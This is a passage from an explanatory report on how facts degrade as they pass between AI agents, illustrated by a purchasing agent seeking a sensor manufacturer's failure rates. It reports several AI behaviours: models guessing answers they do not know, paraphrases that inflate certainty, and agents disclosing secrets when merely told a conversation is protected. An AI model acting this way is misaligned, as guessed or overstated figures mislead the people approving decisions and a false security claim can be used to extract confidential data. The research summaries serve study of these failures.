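After five handoffs that is 77%, and it never falls below 75%, however long the chain. An agent can repair an error only if it has knowledge or evidence beyond the message. A subagent with the sensor's data sheet might notice that a rate "per thousand hours" has become a rate per year, while one that sees only the message probably won't.

Ganguly and colleagues used this idea to predict which answers were wrong in teams of four small Qwen models. Their method separately estimates how an exchange affects the receiver when the sender is right and when it is wrong. It predicted wrong answers somewhat better than an established method, but it can score an exchange only after the receiver has replied.

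The formula can be too optimistic when agents talk back and forth, because one error can reach many agents and then return to the agents that had rejected it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this as an epidemic. In a network where every agent hears from d others, an error spreads at first if

rate of adopting an error from one neighbour × d > rate of correcting errors.

With an adoption rate of 10% and a correction rate of 30%, errors die out if each agent hears from two others and spread if each hears from four. This matters less for the purchasing agent, whose chain runs in one direction, than inside a large company whose agents share a discussion.

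### What rewriting does to a claim

Even when an agent only rewords a message before handing it on, the wording often becomes more certain. For *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one case, a radiologist listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature of an X-ray, and the model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

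Depending on the model and the task, 12% to 75% of the rewritten sentences expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. These percentages are rough because another model made the judgments, and human raters often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

Repeated paraphrasing increased the distortion in the medical text, though by less than the compounding formula predicts. A Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each round had affected a fifth of the sentences still intact, the total after five would have been 67%. In the scientific text, most of the change came with the first rewrite. Belem and colleagues found that better prompts reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

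A manufacturer's agent might write "about 2%, judging by returns so far". A single rewording could turn this into "2%", and the purchasing agent would then have no reason to ask about sensors that customers never returned.

The kind of rewriting also affects how fast facts disappear. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. With news articles, a Llama model lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, and a Mistral model more than five times as fast. One article described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock. Tighter instructions and less random word choice slowed the decline.

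People aren't necessarily better at this. *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) compared chains of five summaries, each 50 to 60 words long and based on the one before. In some chains five people wrote one summary each, and in others a language model wrote all five. An automated test of whether the last summary followed from the source scored the human chains at 0.46 out of 1 and the models' chains at 0.66 to 0.82. This result deserves little weight, because Acharjee and colleagues conclude that the models' chains drifted most, which contradicts their own figures.

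### How 346 wrong numbers travelled

Rewording is a mild kind of handoff. When an agent calculates from a figure it received, the original figure may disappear from the text, which makes an error in it harder to find. Singh and Pawar (2026) measured this in *The Hallucination Snowball* with a chain of four agents that answered questions about companies' financial filings. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios from them, a writer turned the analysis into a report, and a reviewer checked it for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text.

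Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors across 140 questions after the researcher's step. They changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the report because it is consistent.

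They then tried to find the errors at each stage in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the right answers, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Text examined | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
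| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

More than half of the decline in GPT-4o's detection rate came at the first handoff, where the analyst turned figures into calculations. The reviewer changed little, so that handoff made little difference. At least one of the two methods had found each error at some stage, but by the end neither could find 23.7% of them.

In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the chain with no checks, with one check at the end, and with a check after every handoff. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check after every handoff. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6% without checks to 68.6% with a check after every handoff.

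The experiment makes final checks look worse than they are. The final check could flag an error but not correct it, so it couldn't lower the survival rate, and the 2.3-point difference is probably due to chance. A check that could send the report back might have helped a great deal, because in the first experiment the program still recognised two thirds of the errors in the finished report.

The checks at every handoff also had the advantage of reference answers to compare each number with. A purchasing agent has no such answers, because the true failure rate is what it is trying to find out. Its closest substitute is the fault log or a sample of it, so checking at handoffs requires access to records somewhere along the chain.

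Singh and Pawar recommend placing the first check before anyone calculates from the figures. That advice is sound, since the first check alone found 75.4% of the 346 errors and all three together found 76.9%. Their claim that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are in prose is weaker. They base it on the last check, which found only 10.7% of the errors. But the earlier checks had already helped to remove most of them, and only 24.6% were still in the text, so the last check may have caught as many as 43% of those left.

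Finding an error didn't always repair the report. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the false number without supplying the correct one. A purchasing agent that rejects a supplier's figure has the same problem, because it still needs a figure.

The chains ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. A newer Qwen model found 87.0% of the errors in the researcher's figures, while GPT-4o found 72.0%, but Singh and Pawar only projected how the Qwen model would do later in the chain. False dollar amounts were harder to detect than false percentages because a company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher, although a failure rate of 2% instead of 3% would be just as plausible.

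### What extra layers lose and keep out

A purchasing agent that has to read hundreds of documents can read them all itself or divide them among subagents that report back. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) calculated how many findings reach the purchasing agent in each case.

Suppose there are N findings and k levels of agents, counting the one at the top, and that every agent receives the same number of items, b. Then b multiplied by itself k times equals N. An agent keeps any one item with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone and δ, the *crowding exponent*, measures how quickly that chance falls as more items compete for attention. A finding has to survive k agents, so its chance of reaching the top is

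(C × b^(−δ))ᵏ = Cᵏ × N^(−δ).

Multiplying by N gives the expected number of findings that arrive, which Rong He calls the yield:

Y = Cᵏ × N^(1−δ).

The crowding penalty depends only on N, because shorter reading lists reduce crowding at each level but add levels, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each extra level reduces the yield by a further factor of C. Instructions pass in the other direction, and an agent may misunderstand them, which also lowers the yield. Rong He estimated from 1,012 records of multi-agent runs that about one set of instructions in sixteen goes wrong, which multiplies the yield by 0.939 for every level after the first.

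The estimates of C and δ, from 600 recorded runs of a research agent that searched the web, are 0.571 and 0.34. Crowding reduced the share of pages the agent opened. Among pages that appeared when the agent had 6 to 12 chances left to open one, it eventually opened 11.5% of those that appeared when it had seen 5 to 15 addresses and 3.0% of those that appeared when it had seen more than 250.

Extra layers have a benefit too. The top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so a false statement there can affect every later step, and an agent with subagents below it reads far fewer items. With 100 findings and a 2% chance that any item the top agent reads is wrong, the model gives these results:

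| Levels of agents | Findings that reach the final answer | Items the top agent reads | Chance that none of those items is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 100 | 13% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 | 82% |
| 3 | 3.4 | about 5 | 91% |

Two levels are best here if the buyer wants as many findings as possible without any contamination. In Rong He's model, even very large tasks rarely need more than a few levels.

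The value of C is a poor guide to what a subagent's report would lose. It is the share of results that the agent named in its next turn, by web address or by distinctive words from the title, across 550 searches that each returned a single result. A result counts as lost even if the agent rightly ignored it as irrelevant, or read it and used it later without naming it. The measure also involves no second agent, because the search result enters the agent's own context. If the purchasing agent asks a subagent for one specific failure rate, the chance of getting it back should be much higher than 57%. Rong He acknowledges that unneeded items make the estimate too low, by an unknown amount.

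The protective effect follows from the model's assumptions rather than from a measurement. The model assumes that a subagent's summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single raw item, which requires the subagent to filter out most of the errors it reads. Singh and Pawar's agents instead passed along many false figures. A layer protects the purchasing agent only if the agents in it reject errors, for instance by comparing several documents.

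### When several agents do better than one

A team of agents can outperform a single agent even though handoffs can lose information, but this depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving both roughly equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded in 34.9% of tasks and a team with a coordinator in 63.1%. On a Minecraft planning task, the single agent succeeded in 56.8%, the coordinated team in 28.2%, and agents that worked separately in 17.0%.

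The difference comes from how the work divides. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combined what they found. Each agent brought in evidence that the others hadn't seen, which Ao and colleagues' theorem requires for a network to gain. In the planning task, every step depended on the previous one, so the agents used their budget to explain to each other what a single agent would have remembered.

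The successful teams also checked work at the handoffs. Coordinators compared the agents' reasoning before combining it, and in teams without a coordinator the agents challenged one another's answers. Teams with such checks made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. Teams whose agents worked separately, with a last agent that only joined their outputs, made 4.6% more than single agents. A coordinator helped most with omissions, cutting the rate at which agents forgot earlier facts to 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

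Fewer factual errors didn't always lead to more completed tasks. Across all six sets of tasks, coordinated teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents have improved a great deal since then, so fewer tasks may now benefit from a team.

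The study's error amplification figures need care because their definition has changed. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of an earlier version, Kim and Liu (2026) describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They put it at 17.2 times for agents that work separately and 4.4 times for coordinated teams. The full paper now defines these numbers as a measure of extra work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text the agents produced.

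The ratio of failed tasks is far smaller, at about 1.1 to 1.3, so multiplying a sensor's reporting error by 17 would be badly wrong. Agents that worked separately failed 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification measure had no significant effect on success.

### Errors that every agent shares

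Coordinators and voting help when one agent is wrong and the others aren't, but much less when all the agents have read the same false statement. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in the documents for questions that require facts from several sources, and tested six team structures with three Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared documents saw the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent saw it.

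Five subagents that start from the manufacturer's data sheet therefore count as one source, like the two resellers who relied on it. Giving one subagent a laboratory report would help more than adding a sixth subagent with the same data sheet.

Yu and colleagues also built REPA, a model that improves on the compounding formula by measuring each agent separately. They run a team twice on the same question, once with an error and once without, and record how much each agent's input and output change. From many such pairs of runs, they estimate how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input. They then multiply these responses along each path through the team and add the results where paths meet. If one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on half of that, 40% of the original change remains.

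The model ranked situations well by how far an error would spread. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the steps in between. The model was only slightly better than that method at predicting the size of the effect. A designer could therefore use it to find the most vulnerable handoff, but not to estimate how large the risk is.

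The vulnerable point was also a good place to add evidence. Yu and colleagues used their model to select one agent and gave it retrieved documents. Accuracy averaged 19 points higher than in teams without retrieval, and the teams used 16% more tokens. With all three models, this worked better than giving the documents to the agents at the start, and it used fewer tokens. All the tests used Qwen models and fixed team structures, so the best position may differ in other setups.

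### When the first answer is a guess

Even if every handoff works perfectly, the final answer can be wrong because the first agent may not have known the right one. Language models often answer even when they don't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

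Suppose a manufacturer's agent gets 80 of 100 questions right and can't answer the other 20. If it guesses on 59% of those, the buyer receives about 92 answers, of which 12, or 13%, are wrong. If it guesses on 4%, the buyer receives about 81 answers, and only 1% are wrong. The agent knows the same amount in both cases, but its answers are much safer to act on when it guesses less.

These rates come from a test of what models know, and an agent that can search the fault log has less need to guess. It may still guess at facts the log doesn't contain, such as how the sensors behave at minus 25 degrees if no customer has used them at that temperature. The agent might estimate a 2% fault rate from similar products, and after the figure passes through two more agents, the text may no longer show that it was an estimate rather than a count.

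Adding handoffs can't help agents detect a guess unless one of them looks at other evidence. A guessed failure rate is likely to be as plausible as Singh and Pawar's false dollar amounts, because a model bases its guess on typical rates.

### Fitting the request to the chain

The buyer's agent should first find out what happened to the answer before it arrived. It can ask the manufacturer's agent whether it read the log itself, and the designer can trace the steps on the buyer's own side. What the agents did at each handoff matters more than the number of handoffs. A program can copy "2,000 failures among 100,000 units" from one message into the next ten times without losing any information, but a single agent that turns the two counts into "very reliable" removes nearly all of it.

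| What happened on the way | What the buyer's agent should request |
|---|---|
| One agent read the records and answered | The figure, its definition and period, and whether the agent counted or estimated it |
| An agent calculated from another agent's figures | The figures from before the calculation |
| Several agents reworded the answer | The first written version, or the first agent's reply to the same question |
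| Several agents answered from one document | That document, or evidence from a different source |
| Agents read different records and a coordinator compared them | The combined answer and any disagreements |

Most of these requests are for something that existed one or two steps earlier, when it was still short and easier to check, and none requires the full log. If the answer has passed through several calculations and nobody can produce the earlier figures, the buyer should ask for the records or compare the answer with a random sample of them. Labels that stay with a claim from one agent to the next would make the earlier steps easier to trace.

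The designer can also shorten the chain on the buyer's side. A subagent that condenses six suppliers' replies can pass on each supplier's exact figures and conditions and summarise only the rest. The purchasing agent then reads a few more lines, but the numbers it will act on are rewritten one fewer time.

Instructions also go wrong at handoffs, so the question needs the same care as the answer. If the purchasing agent tells its subagent to find the failure rate at minus 25 degrees, and the subagent asks the manufacturer only for "the failure rate", the reply may be accurate and arrive intact but answer the wrong question. The purchasing agent can catch this if the manufacturer's agent includes the question it received with its answer.

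## Writing the request, and what to do when records are withheld

A good request asks only for the facts needed for the decision and specifies their definition, units and period. A request for "the failure rate" leaves the manufacturer's agent to choose all three, and a request for everything may bring a refusal or a log that the buyer's agent can't use.

### A poor request and a better one

A poor request might read:

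> Please send us your reliability data and tell us whether you recommend your sensors for our cold warehouses. We can pay up to $90 each and can't accept more than 5% failures a year.

A better one would be:

> We are choosing a temperature sensor for warehouses kept at minus 25 degrees. Please cover every unit of your standard model that you shipped between 1 January 2024 and 30 June 2025 for use below minus 20 degrees, and report on each unit's first 12 months after shipment. Count a unit as failed if it stopped reporting for a day or gave a reading at least two degrees wrong, even if someone later repaired or recalibrated it. Give the number of units shipped, the number that failed in each way, the number still working after 12 months and the number whose condition you don't know. List any group of units you left out, with its size and your reason. Reply with a table that gives the source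 of each figure, the date you looked it up and whether it is a count or an estimate. If you can't supply a figure, say whether you don't have it or can't share it. Please send only these facts for now. We will ask for your advice afterwards.

The better request still names the decision, so the manufacturer's agent can mention something the buyer didn't think to ask about, such as batteries that lose charge in the cold. But it leaves out the buyer's limits, because an agent that knows the limit is 5% knows which answer will win the order, and one that knows the budget is $90 has little reason to offer $70.

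A request for "reliability data" could return fifty fault-free histories, or an average over sensors mostly in heated offices. Asking about every unit of one sensor model used in the cold rules out both and gives the buyer a total to check the reply against.

The period matters because newer sensors have had less time to fail. Suppose the manufacturer shipped 10,000 sensors at a steady pace over the past year, and 4% fail in their first year, at an even rate. The average unit has been in use for six months, so about 200 have failed. The manufacturer's agent could truthfully report that 2% of this year's units have failed, which is half the first-year rate. Following every unit for 12 months avoids the error.

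The definition of failure covers recalibrated units so that drifting sensors count.

The request includes units in unknown condition because they can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose the manufacturer shipped 3,000 units, of which 60 failed, 2,400 still worked after a year and 540 have no follow-up record. Dividing 60 by 3,000 gives 2%, but this assumes that all 540 still work. If they all failed, the rate is 20%, so a reply that gives only the 2% figure leaves out this uncertainty.

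Some exclusions are reasonable, such as units that engineers destroyed in stress tests. Others aren't, such as units that customers supposedly mishandled by installing them in a freezer. If the reply gives the size of each excluded group, the buyer can add a group back without asking again.

A program can read a table directly, so no agent has to reword the figures before they reach the purchasing agent. The label "count" or "estimate" shows whether the manufacturer recorded a figure or its agent guessed it. Advice comes last, as in Maier and colleagues' table request, because it is the part a vendor's agent can steer most easily. The advice may still be useful, and by then the buyer can compare it with the facts.

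### What the buyer should keep to itself

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when bargaining agents learn more about each other. They ran ten models, usually with the same model on every side, and told each agent to maximise its own gain. With the least information, an agent knew only its own values or costs. With coarse information, it also got a hint, such as which of two goods the other agent preferred. With full information, it knew the other side's exact values or costs.

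In the first game, two agents exchanged goods. Suppose agent A holds two units of X and agent B holds two units of Y. A values each X at 1 and each Y at 3, while B values each X at 3 and each Y at 1.

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two X for two Y | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One X for two Y | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If A knows B's exact values, it can tell that B would still profit from the last exchange. A may then demand that exchange, even though B's profit would fall by more than A's would rise. These values are invented, but two Claude Sonnet 5 agents made these three exchanges in one market, the first with the least information, the second with coarse information and the third with full information.

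Across 90 markets, the effect of going from coarse to full information depended on the model. Total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol and from 97.2% to 88.4% for GPT-5.1. They rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, despite the example above, and from 68.9% to 79.0% for GPT-6 Luna.

The second game is closer to a purchase. A seller with cost c and a buyer with value v bargain over a price p, and Erdogan and colleagues score the result as

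4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

The score is 1 if the agents split the gain equally and 0 if they don't agree or one of them takes the whole gain. With a cost of $50 and a value of $90, a price of $70 scores 1 and a price of $85 scores 0.44. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%, but the agreements were much less equal, and their average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

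With full information and only two messages, an offer and a reply, GPT-5.1's sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they replied. With six messages, the shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. A buyer that has revealed its limit should therefore avoid a format in which the vendor makes a single final offer.

Full information did the most damage in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. With every model, sellers asked for more, and with nearly every model, buyers offered less, so profitable trades failed. Total gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum with Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4% to 62.1% with Grok 4.7.

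More detail helped when good deals were hard to find. With ten kinds of goods to exchange instead of two, full information improved the result for nine of the ten models. When a mediator received full information and proposed exchanges to maximise the total, the result was nearly the best possible.

The agents in these games learned about each other's preferences and costs, never about whether the goods worked, so the results are a reason for the buyer to keep its price limit private, but not for a manufacturer to withhold failure counts. The games were also short and simple, and one side can gain even when the joint result falls. In one group of markets, full information raised the result of GPT-6 Sol's second agent by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the first agent's by 22.5. The sensor buyer can give coarse information by saying that accuracy in the cold matters more to it than battery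 life, without putting a price on either.

### When the records sit in someone else's software

A manufacturer willing to answer may still be unable to let an outside agent look up the figures, because its records sit in another company's system. SAP, for example, sells software in which businesses record their orders, deliveries and returns. In April 2026 it published a new policy on its application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to exchange data. SAP (2026) prohibits using these APIs, except through routes it endorses, with AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", which describes most agents. It also prohibits large-scale data extraction.

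In Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* (2026), published in May, SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, said that outside agents had to go through Joule, SAP's own assistant, over A2A. By July that description was too strong. SAP had begun to roll out a gateway that turns existing APIs into MCP tools, and it allowed customers to use other companies' MCP servers at their own risk, according to *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026) by ASUG, an SAP user group. In slides for customers, SAP (2026) denies that the policy forces anyone to use Joule. By October, SAP's chief technology officer was promising "full interoperability" with outside agents through an agent gateway, according to Tredger's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (2026).

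These routes give an agent different kinds of answer. Joule interprets the question and returns a conclusion. The MCP gateway returns data for the outside agent to interpret, but Techzine reports that it costs extra per call and leaves out SAP's map of how the data relate. A separate product handles bulk extraction. SAP prefers the Joule route because its own agents "have the context", as one of its software architects told ASUG's members. Techzine objects that two models then interpret every request, which adds cost and delay and makes the result less predictable.

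SAP's main public reasons are load and security. Agents with little context tend to work by trial and error and send far more requests than people do. ASUG reports that SAP had to slow some customers' traffic to protect others. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told ERP Today that the company has to throttle interfaces that receive millions of calls (*SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*). SAP also cites attacks on the software that connects agents to data.

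Critics see the restrictions as an attempt to tie customers to SAP's own AI. According to Färbinger's *SAP API Disruption* (2026), the German-speaking SAP user group considers them unacceptable. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) advises technology chiefs to push back. Techzine argues that rate limits would have dealt with the traffic, and that if Joule, SAP's assistant, were better, customers would choose it without a rule.

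Load and security justify limits on how much an agent may request and how it identifies itself, but they don't explain why SAP's agent should do the interpreting. SAP's argument about context is stronger, since Rumiantsau and Fokeev found that models query a database much better when they have a description of it. SAP could publish such a description, but it regards much of that knowledge as its own. In an article it paid VentureBeat to run, SAP distinguishes a customer's transactions from the definitions and relationships SAP has built over five decades, and objects to agents extracting the latter.

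Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, started from the opposite position. In April 2026 it announced Headless 360, which makes every function of its platform available to programs (PPC Land, *Salesforce Headless 360 kills the browser and opens everything to AI agents*, 2026). In August, it presented an MCP server for any AI agent. One motive, according to Capelouto's *Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot* (2026), is fear that companies built around AI will replace software firms that stay closed.

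Some software companies charge for outside agents' access, or plan to. In October, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, as a step toward charging for their use. By 3 December, Salesforce's pricing distinguished two types of agent, and the more autonomous type will use up paid credits on the MCP server, according to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026). PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) reports that ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' internal processes, charges for each action an outside agent completes.

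When each action carries a fee, precise requests cost less. An agent that opens 3,000 sensor histories one at a time may pay for 3,000 actions, while one that asks for the count may pay for only one. The fee also makes checking more expensive, because the agent has to open individual records to check.

Websites restrict agents too. A site's owner can list unwelcome programs in a file called robots.txt, but this works only if the programs obey it. The owner can also install software that detects and blocks them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for users, accusing the company of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Site owners restrict agents to limit server load, protect customers'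 accounts and keep the income from human visitors.

Blocking can bias what the buyer's agent reads. A manufacturer wants agents to see its product pages, while a customer forum or a testing magazine may block them. The agent should list the pages it couldn't open, so that nobody assumes a blocked forum had no complaints.

### What the law gives a right to

*ECCO should scrutinise SAP* (2026), by CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, argues that SAP's restrictions may breach the EU's Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), which has applied since 12 September 2025. CISPE's complaint mainly concerns the part of the Act that helps customers move their data between cloud services. That part could help the manufacturer get its own records out of SAP's software, and SAP's policy doesn't limit any data export that the law requires. But neither gives the manufacturer's customers a right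 to those records.

Another part of the Act covers *connected products*, such as networked temperature sensors, which collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit it. A product's *user*, the person or company that owns, rents or leases it, can demand that whoever holds the data generated by its use hand it over. The holder must provide readily available data free of charge, in a machine-readable format, with the information needed to interpret it.

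The Act makes a distinction similar to the one between raw data and conclusions. According to its preamble, it covers raw data and data pre-processed to make them understandable, such as a voltage converted into a temperature. It excludes information that the holder has inferred or derived through additional investment, especially with complex proprietary algorithms, unless the two sides agree otherwise. A warehouse company could claim the temperature readings from its own sensors, but probably not a "health score" that the manufacturer calculates from them. Technicians' notes on returned units are probably excluded too, because the sensor didn't generate them.

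A company that hasn't bought any sensors isn't a user and can't claim other customers' data, but it has two indirect routes. Before a sale, the seller must tell the customer what type of data the product can generate, in what format and roughly how much. An existing user can also ask the holder to send the user's data to a third party, so another cold-storage company willing to help could have its sensors' readings sent to the buyer. The buyer could then look for gaps and drift without relying on the manufacturer's count.

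These rights have limits. The holder can require measures to protect trade secrets, and in exceptional cases can refuse if disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. The recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would widen the grounds for refusal where trade secrets might reach countries with weaker protection. A buyer should check the version in force when it makes its request. For anything outside the Act, including the manufacturer's fault log, the buyer needs a contract, and it has the most influence over the terms before it places the order.

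### Why an honest vendor may refuse

The fault log may be valuable in itself. It might show, for instance, which seal keeps a sensor accurate at minus 25 degrees, and the buyer could pass that detail to a cheaper supplier. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem. A buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, give the case of an inventor who has to reveal enough of an idea to attract an investor's money. The investor may then use the idea without paying, so both hold back and the deal stalls.

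A seller's refusal to share records is therefore weaker evidence that its sensors are bad than Grossman's and Milgrom's argument implies, because that argument assumes disclosure costs the seller nothing. Three techniques let a buyer get an answer from the records without the seller handing them over.

The buyer can send its query to the manufacturer, which runs it on its own system and returns only the result. The buyer then controls the definitions but has to trust that the manufacturer ran the query unchanged on the complete table.

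The manufacturer faces a risk as well, because totals can expose individual customers. If the buyer asks for the total number of failures at all 41 cold sites, and then for the total without one bakery, it can subtract to get the bakery's count. The manufacturer can refuse queries about small groups, limit the number of queries, or add a little random noise to each result. If the noise changes a count of 60 failures among 3,000 units by up to 10, the rate stays between 1.7% and 2.3%, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but the same noise would make the count for a site with three failures useless.

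A neutral third party, such as a testing laboratory or an auditor, can read the full log and report only the agreed figures. Both sides have to trust it to be competent and discreet. The buyer should also ask who chose and pays it, since a laboratory that depends on the manufacturer for work has a reason to be lenient. Even a careful laboratory may report the wrong rate if the log it receives is incomplete.

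A *trusted execution environment* replaces that third party with hardware. It is a protected area of a processor where a program can run with its data hidden even from the machine's owner. The hardware can issue an *attestation*, a proof of which program is running. Stephenson and colleagues proposed using this for negotiations in a design called an NDAI zone, which Bottazzi and Park describe. The two sides' agents enter the environment and can disclose everything to each other. If they reach a deal, the environment outputs the contract. If they don't, the program deletes the whole conversation, whereas human negotiators couldn't forget what they had heard. The buyer's agent could read the full fault log in such an environment, including customers' names, but couldn't take any of it away unless the two sides agreed.

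The agents have to recognise when they are in a safe environment, and current models do this badly. Bottazzi and Park had ten models play the seller of an invention and reply to an investor's question. They varied the evidence about security and had another model score how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Evidence the seller's agent received | Average disclosure |
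|---|---|
| A statement that the environment isn't protected | 0.30 |
| A statement that it is protected | 0.45 |
| The same statement and a passed attestation | 0.47 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation. A successful one had mixed effects, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowering GPT-4o's by 0.53. On average, an unproven claim that the conversation was protected raised disclosure much more than the proof did, so an attacker might obtain secrets just by making that claim.

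The experiment simulated the environment and the attestations. It also took disclosure as a sign that the model believed disclosing was safe, although a model may have other reasons to hold back. It still suggests that a designer shouldn't leave this judgment to the model. Ordinary software can check the attestation and give the agent access to the secret records only if the check succeeds.

| Method | What the buyer still has to trust | What the manufacturer still has to trust |
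|---|---|---|
| Query on the manufacturer's system | That the manufacturer ran it unchanged on the full table | That the results don't expose a customer |
| Neutral third party | Its competence and independence, and that it received the full log | That it keeps the log secret |
| Protected environment | The hardware and the program, and that the manufacturer loaded the full log | The hardware and the program, and that the agreed output reveals no more than intended |

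An attestation shows which program ran but doesn't show whether the program's data were complete or accurate. If the manufacturer never recorded the drifting sensors as faults, all three methods will give the wrong answer.

### When the answer is still no

The buyer's agent can test the manufacturer's stated reason for refusing by changing the request so that the reason no longer applies. If the manufacturer cites customer privacy, the agent can ask for counts without names or sites. If it cites the work involved, the agent can pick one month of shipments and ask only about those. If it cites trade secrets, the agent can propose a laboratory that both sides accept.

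Each further refusal is stronger evidence that the sensors are bad, because there are fewer innocent reasons for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the buyer initially sees a 30% chance that the true failure rate is above its limit, and that 40% of manufacturers with good sensors and 60% of those with bad ones would refuse to hand over the full log. A refusal then raises the 30% only to 39%. But if 5% of the good manufacturers and 50% of the bad ones would refuse even anonymous counts, that refusal raises it to 81%. A designer would have to estimate the real percentages from experience.

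If the figures remain unavailable, the buyer can change the deal so that it depends less on them. The manufacturer may agree to pay for every failure above 2%, which costs it little if its claim is true. The buyer can also order a hundred sensors first and run them in its own freezers through a winter. This gives it its own records and, in the EU, a legal right to the sensors' data. Or it can choose another supplier that provides the figures.

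The purchasing agent should tell its principal which facts it requested, which it didn't get, and what reason the manufacturer gave for withholding them. It shouldn't substitute a typical failure rate for a missing one, because the person who approves the order may mistake that figure for the manufacturer's own.

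## Keeping sources attached as an answer is passed on

The person who approves the sensor order can't check the manufacturer's failure rate without a record of where it came from, so every agent that handles the figure has to pass that record on.

### What the record needs to contain

Suppose the manufacturer's agent counts 60 failures among 3,000 sensors shipped to cold sites and reports a rate of 2%. The figure needs a provenance record with at least four entries.

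| Entry | Example | What the buyer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The shipment table and the numbers of 60 return tickets | Whether the records exist and yield the figure |
| Version and date | The log as it stood on 31 March | Whether later returns have changed the figure |
| Each step, and who performed it | A program removed the stress-test units, and an agent divided failures by shipments | Where an error or a questionable choice entered |
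| Origin | The manufacturer's repair desk | Whether another report rests on the same records |

The date matters because the log keeps changing. If customers return another 15 failed sensors by June, the rate rises to 2.5%. An agent that read the log in March and one that read it in June would report different rates, and both would be right. Without the dates, the buyer might suspect one of them of lying.

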